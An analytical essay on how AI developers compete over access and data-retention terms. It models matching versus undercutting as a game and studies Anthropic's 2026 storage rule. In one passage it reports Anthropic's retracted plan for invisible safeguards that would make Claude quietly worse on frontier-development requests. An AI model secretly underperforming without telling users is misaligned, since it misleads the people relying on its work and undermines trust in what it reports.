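# How one AI developer's access policy affects its rivals: when they match it and when they offer looser terms

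## What an access policy is and who competes over it

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually sell access to them rather than the models themselves. A developer's access policy sets out who may use its model, what they may use it for, what data they must hand over, and in what form the developer releases it. Developers use these conditions to improve safety, comply with the law and protect their models from copying. The conditions also affect sales, since a customer who dislikes one developer's terms can often buy from another.

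A developer may let business customers use its best model only if they allow it to store their prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this in June 2026, with a storage period of 30 days. Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, may be retention-sensitive, meaning that letting a supplier store their data is costly or against the rules they work under. The developer's rivals can match, which means adopting terms about as strict, or undercut, which means offering looser terms to win the customers who object. "Strict" and "loose" only compare how much the terms demand of customers. A rival that undercuts may win some banks, but it also gives up records that would have helped it catch abusers, so it isn't obvious which response is better for the rival.

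### The four parts

Eligibility rules determine who can use a model. Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners, while any commercial customer can buy Claude Fable 5.2. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says let it sell the model more widely. A programme that gives only vetted users access to a model or an ability is called trusted access.

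An access policy also covers the data a customer hands over. Anthropic requires prompts and answers from Fable 5.2 to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that sells the model, unless it exempts the customer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company handles the stored data of customers who use its own API, while data from Amazon's Bedrock service and Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays with the cloud company.

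A developer can restrict how customers use its model through a contract or through software. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. In its technical report on Fable 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would also enforce this rule through safeguards. These would make Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier models and would not be visible to users. Anthropic soon apologised and said it would send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user each time (WinBuzzer, 2026).

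Form of release covers how much of the model the developer hands over. Most leading models run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send requests through an API, an interface for programs. The developer can still limit what these customers see. Anthropic says Claude's customers see at most a summary of the model's reasoning, not the raw text. The API sends the reasoning in encrypted blocks and rejects a returned block if the content around it has been changed. One reason Anthropic gives for these restrictions is to prevent distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open-weight models are the least restricted, since anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It can't store the prompts of people who run that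 copy on their own machines or cut off their access.

A developer can make one part of its access policy stricter in exchange for loosening another. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* includes full logging in the terms for recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only for customers who use them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security work. Those customers give up more data as part of joining the program. A rival that wants to match a policy or offer looser terms therefore has to compare several parts, and its own policy may be stricter in some and looser in others.

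### Storing, reading and training

Storage, human review and training are separate practices, though people often treat them as one when they argue about data terms. A company can store a customer's prompts without letting its staff read them, and it can let staff read them without training a model on them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, builds some of this separation into the settings of Bedrock, its service for using many developers' models. AWS's *Data retention* describes a ranked scale of permissions. Under the lowest setting, `none`, AWS writes nothing to durable storage. Under `default`, it may store data if the model's terms call for it. Under `aws_review`, AWS employees may also read the data. The highest setting, `provider_data_share`, once meant passing the data to the model's developer. AWS keeps this setting for old accounts but says it shares nothing with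 developers today.

Training on customer data doesn't appear on that scale, and developers hardly compete on it for business customers. OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes a similar promise, and so does Google Cloud in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Business customers are therefore left to compare storage and review.

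AI developers commonly store API traffic to monitor for abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days so that it can enforce its usage rules. Anthropic's standard practice for its API is to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Developers store traffic, rather than only checking each request as it arrives, because some abuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags something, and each access is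 recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), an exception under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Customers need approval to get it, and at OpenAI they become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow the rules. Customers without ZDR lost nothing when Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, because Anthropic was already storing their data. Providers compete over retention for the minority of customers who had ZDR or need it.

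"Zero" is not quite accurate, though. The exceptions are worth knowing, because they limit how much looser one developer's ZDR can be than another's:

- Anthropic may keep content that its automated systems flag for up to two years, ZDR or not, and it may keep what the law obliges it to keep. Anthropic also retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that score traffic for signs of abuse.
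- OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the scan finds a suspect image, the company keeps it for a person to check, even for a ZDR customer.
- OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR on particular models from particular customers, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read the content that its classifiers flag.
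- Many features need storage to work at all. Anthropic's file storage and batch processing fall outside ZDR. Google keeps prompts for 30 days when a customer connects a model to Google Maps, and the customer can't turn that off.

### Developers, open weights and customers

A few firms have the most at stake in one another's access terms. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes the business market as an oligopoly, based on a survey of 100 executives at very large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm reports that 78% were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% were using Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models, though Anthropic and Google were gaining. The figures are about a year old and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so they are more reliable for identifying the main competitors than for estimating their current shares.

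The open-weight developers are behind these three, and most of the strongest are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. The gap varies by task, and the group's summary in *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. All these figures exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

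A few months' lag matters less if the older model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Open models also tend to be cheap. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), cited a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that put their cost at about a tenth of closed models' in some uses. If every leading developer insisted on storing customers' data, a customer that doesn't want its data stored could still run an open model from earlier in the year on its own machines, without sending its data to anyone. It would lose the capability lead, which is the extra value of the best model over the next best alternative.

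Large customers already buy from several suppliers. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of technology chiefs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% a year before. Knowles (2026), in *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*, reported that 69% of companies in usage data from the monitoring firm Datadog ran three or more models, though some of those may come from the same developer. A customer with several suppliers can send its sensitive work to the one with looser terms and keep everything else where it is, so developers have more reason to loosen their terms than they would if each customer had a single supplier.

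### How the clouds change the competition

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell the leading developers' models to their own cloud customers. Claude has been on all three clouds for some time. OpenAI's models were tied to Microsoft until an exclusive licence ended in April 2026. They then reached Amazon's cloud and, in October, Google's (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Google also competes with these developers through Gemini, and Amazon through Ergo.

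One effect is that customers can read the terms side by side. Besides the Google Cloud page, they also have AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which sets out what AWS stores for OpenAI's models and for Anthropic's. The table gives the default terms.

| Model | Cloud | What the cloud stores | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Amazon | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it |
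| OpenAI's closed models | Amazon | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated analysis |
| Claude Fable | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if a classifier flags it |
| OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if a classifier flags it |
| Most of Google's own Gemini models | Google | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days; by default none for customers with a master agreement | Google staff |

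OpenAI has the looser terms on Amazon's cloud. On Google's cloud, the two developers' default terms look alike, and Google's own models have the loosest terms for large customers. So the reseller also helps set the access policy, and a comparison between developers can differ by cloud. The documents also conflict in places. Google Cloud tells customers of Claude Fable 5 that they must agree to share the stored data with Anthropic, but Anthropic writes that the data stays in Google's environment.

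On Amazon's cloud the comparison is partly automatic, because a customer can find out which models it can use without reading a contract. Suppose an administrator at a bank sets the company's account to `none`. A programmer there who calls Claude Fable 5.2 will get an error message, but a call to the older Claude Opus 4.8, whose terms permit `none`, will get an answer.

The clouds also lower the switching cost, meaning what a customer spends or loses by moving to another provider. Big companies commit in advance to spending a certain sum with a cloud. OpenAI's head of partnerships told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, that reaching these committed budgets is part of the appeal of selling there. A buyer can then switch to another model on the same cloud without a new supplier or a new budget. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival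 OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI usage will appear on the customer's existing Google invoice and count toward its commitment. That service is still a preview for selected customers, and it launched without the ZDR options Google has promised. Some switching cost remains because a company has to test how a different model performs on its own tasks.

Anthropic applies its storage rule wherever it sells the covered models, so customers can't avoid it by switching resellers. Cloud platforms also offer other developers' models, which makes switching developers the easier way to avoid the rule.

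### Three terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A developer's best response is the access policy that gives it the best result, given its rivals' policies. The best response can change when those policies change.

Two hypothetical developers must each choose between storing customers' data and offering ZDR. Storage helps them catch misuse that could lose them money or damage their reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each earns more by offering ZDR whatever the other does, because ZDR wins customers who don't want their data stored or stops them leaving. Both therefore offer it, and the customers end up divided much as before. Neither developer has the records, so both are worse off than if both had stored the data.

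In a coordination game, each developer does best by matching the other, so either policy can last once both have adopted it. If both store data, a developer that loosened its terms alone would win a few customers but take the blame for any misuse that followed. If both offer ZDR, a developer that tightened its terms alone would lose customers for little gain.

The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers can promise each other to stay strict, but each gains by breaking the promise, so a law, liability rule or something similar has to change the payoffs. In a coordination game, it may be enough for each developer to believe that the other will adopt strict terms. The situation may also be neither game, because a developer with a large capability lead might do best with strict terms whatever its rivals do, while a weaker rival does best with loose ones.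 Neither company would then want to change its policy.

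## A model of when rivals match and when they undercut

The usual worry about competition is that cautious developers risk losing market share to less cautious rivals, for example by delaying a release for more testing (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Whether this risk changes what a developer does depends on the size of the loss, and a game with two developers shows how large it has to be. The numbers in the game are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs.

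### The payoffs

Developers A and B sell equally good models at the same price to 100 customers. Each customer brings in a margin m, the profit before any cost of misuse. A share σ of customers is retention-sensitive. Each developer chooses either strict terms, under which it stores customers' data and uses it to catch abusers, or loose terms, under which it offers ZDR to anyone who wants it.

Misuse costs a developer money through lost sales, legal trouble and clean-up. When both developers have the same terms, the expected cost to each is 4 if the terms are strict and 10 if they are loose. Storing data saves the difference, Δ = 6.

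If only one developer is loose, some abusers move to it. This displaced misuse raises the loose developer's cost by d = 6, to 16, and lowers the strict developer's cost by e = 2, to 2. d is larger than e because the strict developer would have caught many of these abusers anyway. If abusers never moved, d and e would both be zero.

Customers split evenly when the terms are equal. When they differ, all the sensitive customers go to the loose developer and the others still split evenly. The payoffs are then:

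- both strict: 50m − 4 each
- both loose: 50m − 10 each
- strict against a loose rival: 50(1 − σ)m − 2
- loose against a strict rival: 50(1 + σ)m − 16

Suppose both are strict and B considers undercutting. It would win A's half of the sensitive customers, who are worth 50σm. Its misuse cost would rise from 4 to 16, which is Δ + d. So undercutting a strict rival pays if

50σm > Δ + d = 12.

Now suppose B is already loose and A is strict. By loosening too, A would win back its half of the sensitive customers, again worth 50σm. Its misuse cost would rise from 2 to 10, which is Δ + e. So abandoning strict terms against a loose rival pays if

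50σm > Δ + e = 8.

With m = 1, undercutting raises profit once the sensitive share is above 24%, and giving up strict terms when the rival's are already loose raises profit once the share is above 16%. If each customer were worth twice as much, both thresholds would halve. The choice therefore depends on the profit at stake, not the number of customers, so a few large banks could matter more than many small firms. The table gives the payoffs for three values of σ, with m = 1.

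| Sensitive share σ | Both strict | One strict, one loose | Both loose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46 each | strict 33, loose 49 | 40 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 46 each | strict 38, loose 44 | 40 each | Coordination game |
| 0.1 | 46 each | strict 43, loose 39 | 40 each | Both choose strict |

At σ = 0.3, B earns 49 by undercutting a strict A and 46 by matching it. If A is loose, B earns 40 by being loose too and 33 by staying strict. B earns more with loose terms in both cases, and the same holds for A, so both choose loose terms and earn 40 each, although they would earn 46 each if both were strict.

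At σ = 0.2, undercutting a strict rival lowers B's payoff from 46 to 44, and switching to strict terms against a loose rival lowers it from 40 to 38. So the outcome is stable when both developers are strict and also when both are loose. At σ = 0.1, B does better with strict terms whatever its rival does, because too few customers care about retention to make up for the extra misuse that loose terms bring.

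In this game, both developers always make more profit when both are strict than when both are loose, because they split the market either way and strict terms save each of them 6. Customers who dislike having their data stored would rank the outcomes differently.

People who write about AI competition often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety dilemmas built on game theory, includes a scenario in which two fictional developers must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against abuse or quietly loosen them. Each does best by loosening alone and worst by being strict alone, and both do better if both are strict than if both loosen. The game above has the same order of payoffs at σ = 0.3, but the order would change if fewer customers were ready to move, whereas the scenario stipulates it. The customers who move in the scenario are mostly "high-paying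 borderline and malicious users", while in the game above they are legitimate customers with a reason to avoid storage, and the abusers who come with them reduce the looser developer's gain.

### When the first mover succeeds

Rival developers rarely change their access policies on the same day. Suppose both developers offer loose terms and earn 40 each. A then announces strict terms, perhaps after finding abuse that it could have caught with stored data.

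The share of sensitive customers, σ, determines whether B matches A's restriction or A reverses it. At σ = 0.2, A's payoff falls briefly from 40 to 38 until B responds. B would earn 44 by staying loose and 46 by matching, so it matches, and A's payoff rises to 46. At σ = 0.3, B would earn 49 by staying loose and 46 by matching, so it stays loose. This reduces A's payoff to 33, so A does better to return to loose terms and earn 40.

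A developer that has to decide without knowing what its rival will do needs to form a guess. Let p be the probability that the rival will be strict. With m = 1, strict terms have the higher expected payoff if

p > (50σ − 8) / 4.

At σ = 0.2, the developer will be strict only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to be strict too. At σ = 0.22 the threshold is 75%, and at σ = 0.18 it is 25%. In this range, a public commitment by the rival, or a credible report that one is coming, can therefore determine what the developer does. Above σ = 0.24, a commitment makes no difference, because the developer prefers to undercut even when it is certain the rival will be strict.

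### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two firms' choices strategic complements when more of an action by one firm makes the same action more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes that action less attractive. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms in 1985 in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which examines how a firm's action in one market affects its rivals' behaviour in a second. They showed that an aggressive move, such as a lower price, can help or hurt the firm in the second market, depending partly on whether the products there are strategic complements or strategic substitutes.

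In the two-developer game, loosening is a strategic complement, meaning that a developer has more reason to loosen if its rival is loose. Loosening gains it 50σm − 12 if the rival is strict and 50σm − 8 if the rival is loose. The difference of 4 is d − e. Sensitive customers don't contribute to this difference because loosening gains the developer 50σm from them in both cases, by winning the rival's customers if the rival is strict and by recovering its own if the rival is loose.

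The choices become substitutes if e is larger than d. This could happen if the loose developer escapes most of the cost of the misuse it attracts, for example because nobody can trace the harm to its model. With d = 1, e = 3 and σ = 0.16, two strict developers still earn 46 each, and two loose ones earn 40 each. If they differ, the loose one earns 47 and the strict one earns 41. A developer now earns more by undercutting a strict rival (47 rather than 46) and by staying strict when its rival is loose (41 rather than 40). The stable result is one strict developer and one loose one.

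A developer that hopes its restriction will spread should therefore consider who bears the losses when people misuse a looser rival's system. The rival has a reason to match the restriction if it bears them itself, but a reason to keep its looser terms if they fall on victims or the public. In that second case, the strict developer may still prefer to stay strict.

### What a capability lead buys

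The game so far treats the two models as equally good. In practice, a bank may put up with a storage rule to keep the better model, or because moving would mean months of testing. Let c be what storage costs a sensitive customer, g the capability lead of the strict developer's model and s the switching cost, all in dollars a year. The customer leaves a strict leader only if

c > g + s.

Suppose that σ = 0.3 and that c varies evenly among sensitive customers, from $0 to $100,000. For simplicity, assume the developers still split the market evenly when their terms are equal, so the leader has 15 sensitive customers. If g + s is $60,000, only 6 of them leave when the leader is strict and its rival is loose. The leader then earns 50 − 6 − 2 = 42, more than the 40 it would earn by loosening. Without a lead or switching costs, it would earn 33 by staying strict.

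Then the rival releases a better model, and g + s falls to $30,000. Now 10.5 of the 15 customers leave on average, and the strict leader's payoff drops to 37.5, so it should loosen its terms. Loosening becomes the better choice once g + s falls below about $47,000, where the strict leader loses 8 customers. A leader can therefore introduce a restriction that benefits it at launch but not a few months later, even though neither its customers' needs nor the danger of misuse has changed.

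The rival in this example has no reason to undercut while the lead is large, because it would win 6 customers but take on 12 in extra misuse costs. For the leader to stay strict while the follower offers looser terms, the follower must also have lower misuse costs. That is plausible if a weaker model can do less damage. If loosening added 5 to the follower's misuse costs instead of 12, the follower would loosen its terms to win the 6 customers, and the leader would still stay strict.

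A follower is in a worse position than the leader to introduce restrictions alone, because its sensitive customers get a better model as well as looser terms by leaving. They leave as soon as c + g exceeds s.

Leads tend to be short, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a sample of 30 frontier model versions, including 8 from Anthropic, the leading developer in the sample. The median Anthropic release came a week after a rival's frontier release. This suggests that the leader keeps its place by responding quickly to rivals, and that g may shrink and recover several times a year. An access policy that benefits the leader only when g is large is hard to maintain, because customers who need stable terms will plan for the periods when g is small.

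Customers seem to respond to changes in g. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative price and capability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats switching costs, s, as substantial because users keep paying several times the price of open models. This doesn't establish that s is large, since those users may be paying more for a model they think is better, which would be g. The difference matters to a strict developer because a rival's next release can eliminate g in a day, while s declines more slowly.

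### More than two developers

With n equal developers, each has 100/n customers. If all are strict and one loosens, it wins the sensitive customers of all the others, which gives it

100σm(1 − 1/n).

At σ = 0.2 and m = 1, the gain from undercutting is 10 with two developers and 16 with five. If d is unchanged, the extra misuse still costs 12, so undercutting loses money with two developers but is profitable with five.

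Holding d fixed may be wrong, because a lone loose developer could attract abusers from every strict rival. With two developers, d was 6 and the one rival had half the market. If d rises in proportion to the rivals' market share, it would be 9.6 with five developers, where the four rivals have four-fifths of the market. The total cost of undercutting would then be 15.6, slightly less than the gain of 16. With four developers, the gain and the cost would both be 15.

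Even in a market with several developers, only one or two may end up offering loose terms. The first of the five to loosen gets all 20 sensitive customers. A second would share them and get 10, and a third would get 6.7. Loosening raises a developer's misuse cost by at least 8 (from 2 to 10 if it receives no displaced misuse), so the third stays strict, as do the remaining two.

This matters because open-weight models already give the market at least one competitor with loose terms, and some sensitive customers may have left the closed developers for these models. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that downloadable models poorly serve customers who need an accountable supplier. Many banks and hospitals presumably need one, and they are the customers a closed developer could still win by offering ZDR.

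### Competing on privacy

Economists have studied a similar contest among consumer services. *Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) models two firms that offer the same online service and can make money both by charging customers and by exploiting their personal information, for instance through targeted advertising. In the paper, "disclosure" means any such exploitation of personal information, even when the information never leaves the firm.

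The firms first commit to a level of disclosure and then set prices. Customers see both, choose a firm and decide how much information to give it. A customer who values the service at v, gives an amount of information y, faces disclosure level x and pays price p gets

v·y·(1 − y − x) − p.

A service becomes more useful when the customer gives it some information, as when a search engine knows the user's location, but the benefit tails off as the customer gives more. If the firm's level of disclosure is x, the customer's best choice is to give y = (1 − x)/2 of information, which makes the service worth v(1 − x)²/4 before subtracting the price. With no disclosure, the customer gives 0.5 and values the service at v/4. If x rises to 0.5, the customer gives half as much information and the service is worth only v/16. A firm that discloses more therefore gets less information from each customer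 and can't charge as much.

Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane find that the firms usually choose different levels of disclosure. If both chose the same level, customers would see no difference between them and a price war would drive profits to zero. So one firm discloses little and attracts customers who value the service highly, while the other discloses more and, in most cases, pays customers to join. Disclosure levels are also strategic complements, meaning that if one firm discloses more, the other's best response is to disclose more too. The two results are compatible because both firms can increase disclosure and still disclose different amounts.

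They also find that fiercer competition doesn't necessarily improve privacy. A firm under pressure can offer customers a better price or better data terms, and it gives up whichever source of revenue is worth less to it. When customers won't pay much for the service, the firm cuts its price and exploits their data more.

The result in *Competing with Privacy* exposes a weakness in the two-developer game, where the margin m stays the same when the developers match. If the models are interchangeable and the terms are identical, the developers can compete only on price, and m should fall. They would then have a reason to differ even when the misuse costs favour matching. However, the result doesn't carry over directly to the retention of business data. The firms in the paper fund their subsidies with money they earn from the information they exploit. A developer that stores prompts only to catch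 abusers avoids a cost but earns nothing from the prompts, so it has less to give back to customers as a discount.

### Recent models of openness

Since 2025, several researchers have modelled how a profit-seeking developer decides how open to make an AI model. Most of these models don't include a rival that chooses its own policy in response, but they explain some of what the game above assumes.

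In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) analyzes a large technology firm whose model is better than the best open one. The firm can keep its model closed and sell access to outside software producers, or open it and lose that revenue, in which case outsiders help improve the model and the firm's own products benefit. Habibi shows that the firm opens the model if its quality lead is below a certain threshold and keeps it closed if the lead is above. In his data on major releases, a lead 10 points larger on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. This fits the idea that a lead lets a firm set strict terms, although the association can't show that the lead was the cause.

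In Habibi's model, mid-sized firms are the most likely to open their AI models, because small firms have few products that would gain from outside improvements and very large firms hardly need outside help. He also finds that a closed developer should charge less for access than would maximise its current revenue, because every customer it prices out goes to the open model and helps to improve it, which reduces the developer's lead. He names competition between AI developers as a question for later work.

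*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then adapts the model to a specialized field, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets the level above which a model counts as open and penalizes models below it. Without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed, while developers of weak ones choose partial openness so that the second company can afford to improve them. The paper bases the developer's choice on its own model's performance, not on its lead over rivals, so a strong model stays closed even if a rival has just released an equally strong one for free. In practice, such a release is the event most likely to change the developer's decision.

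*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modeling a contest between developers. In the first period, an incumbent sets a fee and a level of openness for its model, and a deployer (a company that builds an application on the model) adapts it for users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee. The paper assumes that the two models are equally capable, so the deployer chooses between them based on fees and the cost of adaptation.

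Using the incumbent's model teaches the deployer how to get the best out of it, and this makes staying cheaper. That is a switching cost, but one the deployer builds up by itself. Openness works in the other direction, since the tools and information that the incumbent publishes also make the entrant's model easier to adopt. The incumbent keeps the deployer if

k·Q ≥ η,

where Q is how much the deployer invested in adapting the model in the first period, k is how strongly experience lowers its later costs, and η is the incumbent's openness.

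The incumbent's strategy depends on k. When k is low, it chooses what Xu and colleagues call Harvest, in which it is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. At a higher k it chooses Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness to make leaving harder. At a still higher k it may choose Dominate, charging a low fee to encourage heavy use, which lets it be more open and still keep the deployer. With the values in one of the paper's examples and k = 0.2, the incumbent can keep the deployer at an openness of up to 0.33 with a high fee and up to 0.82 with a low fee, on a scale that runs to 1.5.

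A rule that forces full openness can backfire. Under Dominate, the incumbent keeps its fee low because it expects to keep the deployer. If full openness makes that impossible, the incumbent switches to Harvest and raises the fee. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. Their work suggests that s isn't fixed in the two-developer game. A developer that plans to tighten its terms later could first raise s by charging low prices.

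*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models when, and to whom, an AI lab should release a new model that helps both software defenders and attackers. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. The attacker still has fewer steps whether the lab gives the model to both at once or withholds it from both, though withholding it leaves both less capable. In the model, the lab does best by giving defenders access first, for a period that balances their gain against the lab's loss from the delay.

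This model includes only one lab. A rival that released a comparable AI model during the waiting period would give attackers what the first lab was withholding, and would probably take some of its customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on outside alternatives. It compares controlled access, a period for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar ability. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction gives attackers an advantage in access. That advantage alone doesn't make release the better choice, because casual misuse and irreversible harm can outweigh it. Each of the four policies comes out best under some assumptions. A rival's model offered on looser terms is one such substitute, so the effect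 of a developer's restriction depends partly on its competitors.

### What the game leaves out

The two-developer game has no prices, but a strict developer could offer its sensitive customers a discount instead of losing them. At σ = 0.3, suppose that a discount of 0.3 per customer is enough to make up for storage. If A can offer it to the 15 sensitive customers alone, it earns 43.5 against a loose rival, more than the 33 it earns without a discount or the 40 it earns by loosening. If it has to cut the price for all 50 customers, it earns 33, the same as with no discount. Whether a discount is better than loosening therefore depends largely on whether the developer can tell which customers are sensitive, which is easier with negotiated contracts than with public price lists.

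The model also assumes the game is played once, while real developers compete again with every release. At σ = 0.3, undercutting brings B an extra 3 at first. If A then switches to loose terms permanently, B loses 6 in every later period. B does better to stay strict if it values next period's profit at more than a third of today's, which most companies would. But the threat of A's response deters B only if A notices quickly and B expects A to respond. It also deters B less if customers who moved to B stay there after A loosens its terms.

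Reputation can change the payoffs in either direction. Some customers may prefer a developer known for catching abuse, which would lower the cost of strict terms. But a scandal at a loose developer may damage trust in the whole industry, and a strict developer that shares the blame anyway has less reason to stay strict. If displaced misuse raised the strict developer's cost by 2 instead of lowering it by 2, e would be −2, and the developer would gain by giving up strict terms against a loose rival at σ above 0.08 instead of 0.16.

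The game includes only the harm that a developer bears. Much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so Δ can be far below the benefit of strict terms to society. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which several competing firms build on one provider's AI, and finds a related gap. Competition leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. The analysis covers common errors such as toxic or unqualified answers and excludes catastrophic risks.

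For rare and severe harms, nobody knows Δ or d precisely, and developers may disagree about them. At σ = 0.2, a developer that estimates Δ at 6 believes it is in a coordination game and is willing to stay strict if its rival does. A developer that estimates Δ at 3 expects to gain 10 and lose 9 by undercutting, so it loosens its terms. Among several developers, the one with the lowest estimate of the harm is likely to loosen its terms first, whether or not its estimate is right.

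## Anthropic's data retention requirement and what rivals did

Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 resembles the case where two developers both offer ZDR and one tightens its terms first. OpenAI didn't match the rule, and after twelve weeks Anthropic relaxed it for some customers. The two-developer game predicts roughly this outcome when many customers are retention-sensitive. But other explanations are possible, because Anthropic changed its price and its model at the same time as its terms and had been studying retention since the winter.

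### The plan behind the rule

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal on data retention in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed or changed goals, preserves the text. The company was offering zero data retention (ZDR) to many customers but believed that offering it to all of them would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. It wanted to find better principles for deciding which customers get which terms and to work out how ZDR use could stay safe as models became more capable.

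The goal called for an internal report by April 1, and staff finished it on March 29. Anthropic had promised either to set a new public goal by May 11 or to say that it wouldn't, and on May 5 it said it wouldn't. It had begun what it called a "major project" on retention for certain future models, and it thought its internal processes would keep the project moving without a public deadline.

Customers and rivals therefore had five weeks' notice that Anthropic might tighten its terms, but they didn't know how far or for which model. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes other developers will take inspiration from its goals and publish their own. In the game, a credible announcement can persuade a rival to match when the sensitive share is in the middle range. Anthropic's announcement was probably too vague to do that, since a rival couldn't tell what terms it would be matching.

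### The rule of June 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and the storage rule took effect the same day. It required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, on Anthropic's own platform and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The research firm Forrester pointed out the next day, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. A company with such an agreement had to accept storage or do without the new models.

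Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns. It gave a second reason in its August 14 risk report, which the security blog ai.rud.is discusses in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Criminals sometimes steal a customer's account or API key and use it to attack that customer. Anthropic had caught several such cases only by looking across many requests over time.

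The second reason applies even to a retention-sensitive customer that seems unlikely to abuse the model, such as a bank. If someone else is using the bank's key, the abuse will show in the bank's traffic, and the bank has more reason than anyone to want it found. In the game, this benefit offsets part of the customer's cost of storage, c.

The rule changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without ZDR. Businesses with ZDR could keep it on older Claude models. They could also turn on storage only in the workspaces where they wanted Fable 5, although a company using Microsoft's cloud had to create a separate subscription to do this. A law firm could have used Fable 5 for its marketing and an older model for its clients' files. But it couldn't use the newest model for its most confidential work, for which it may have been willing to pay the most.

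### How customers reacted

Microsoft was among the first to limit its use of Fable 5. On June 10, Reuters carried a report from The Verge that the company was restricting employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the new requirement (Babu, in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*). The concern was about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft was selling the same model to its cloud customers at the time.

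The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its test questions are private, and a model's score means little if the questions have leaked. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this decision and that many businesses also declined to use the model, but doesn't say how many or how large they were.

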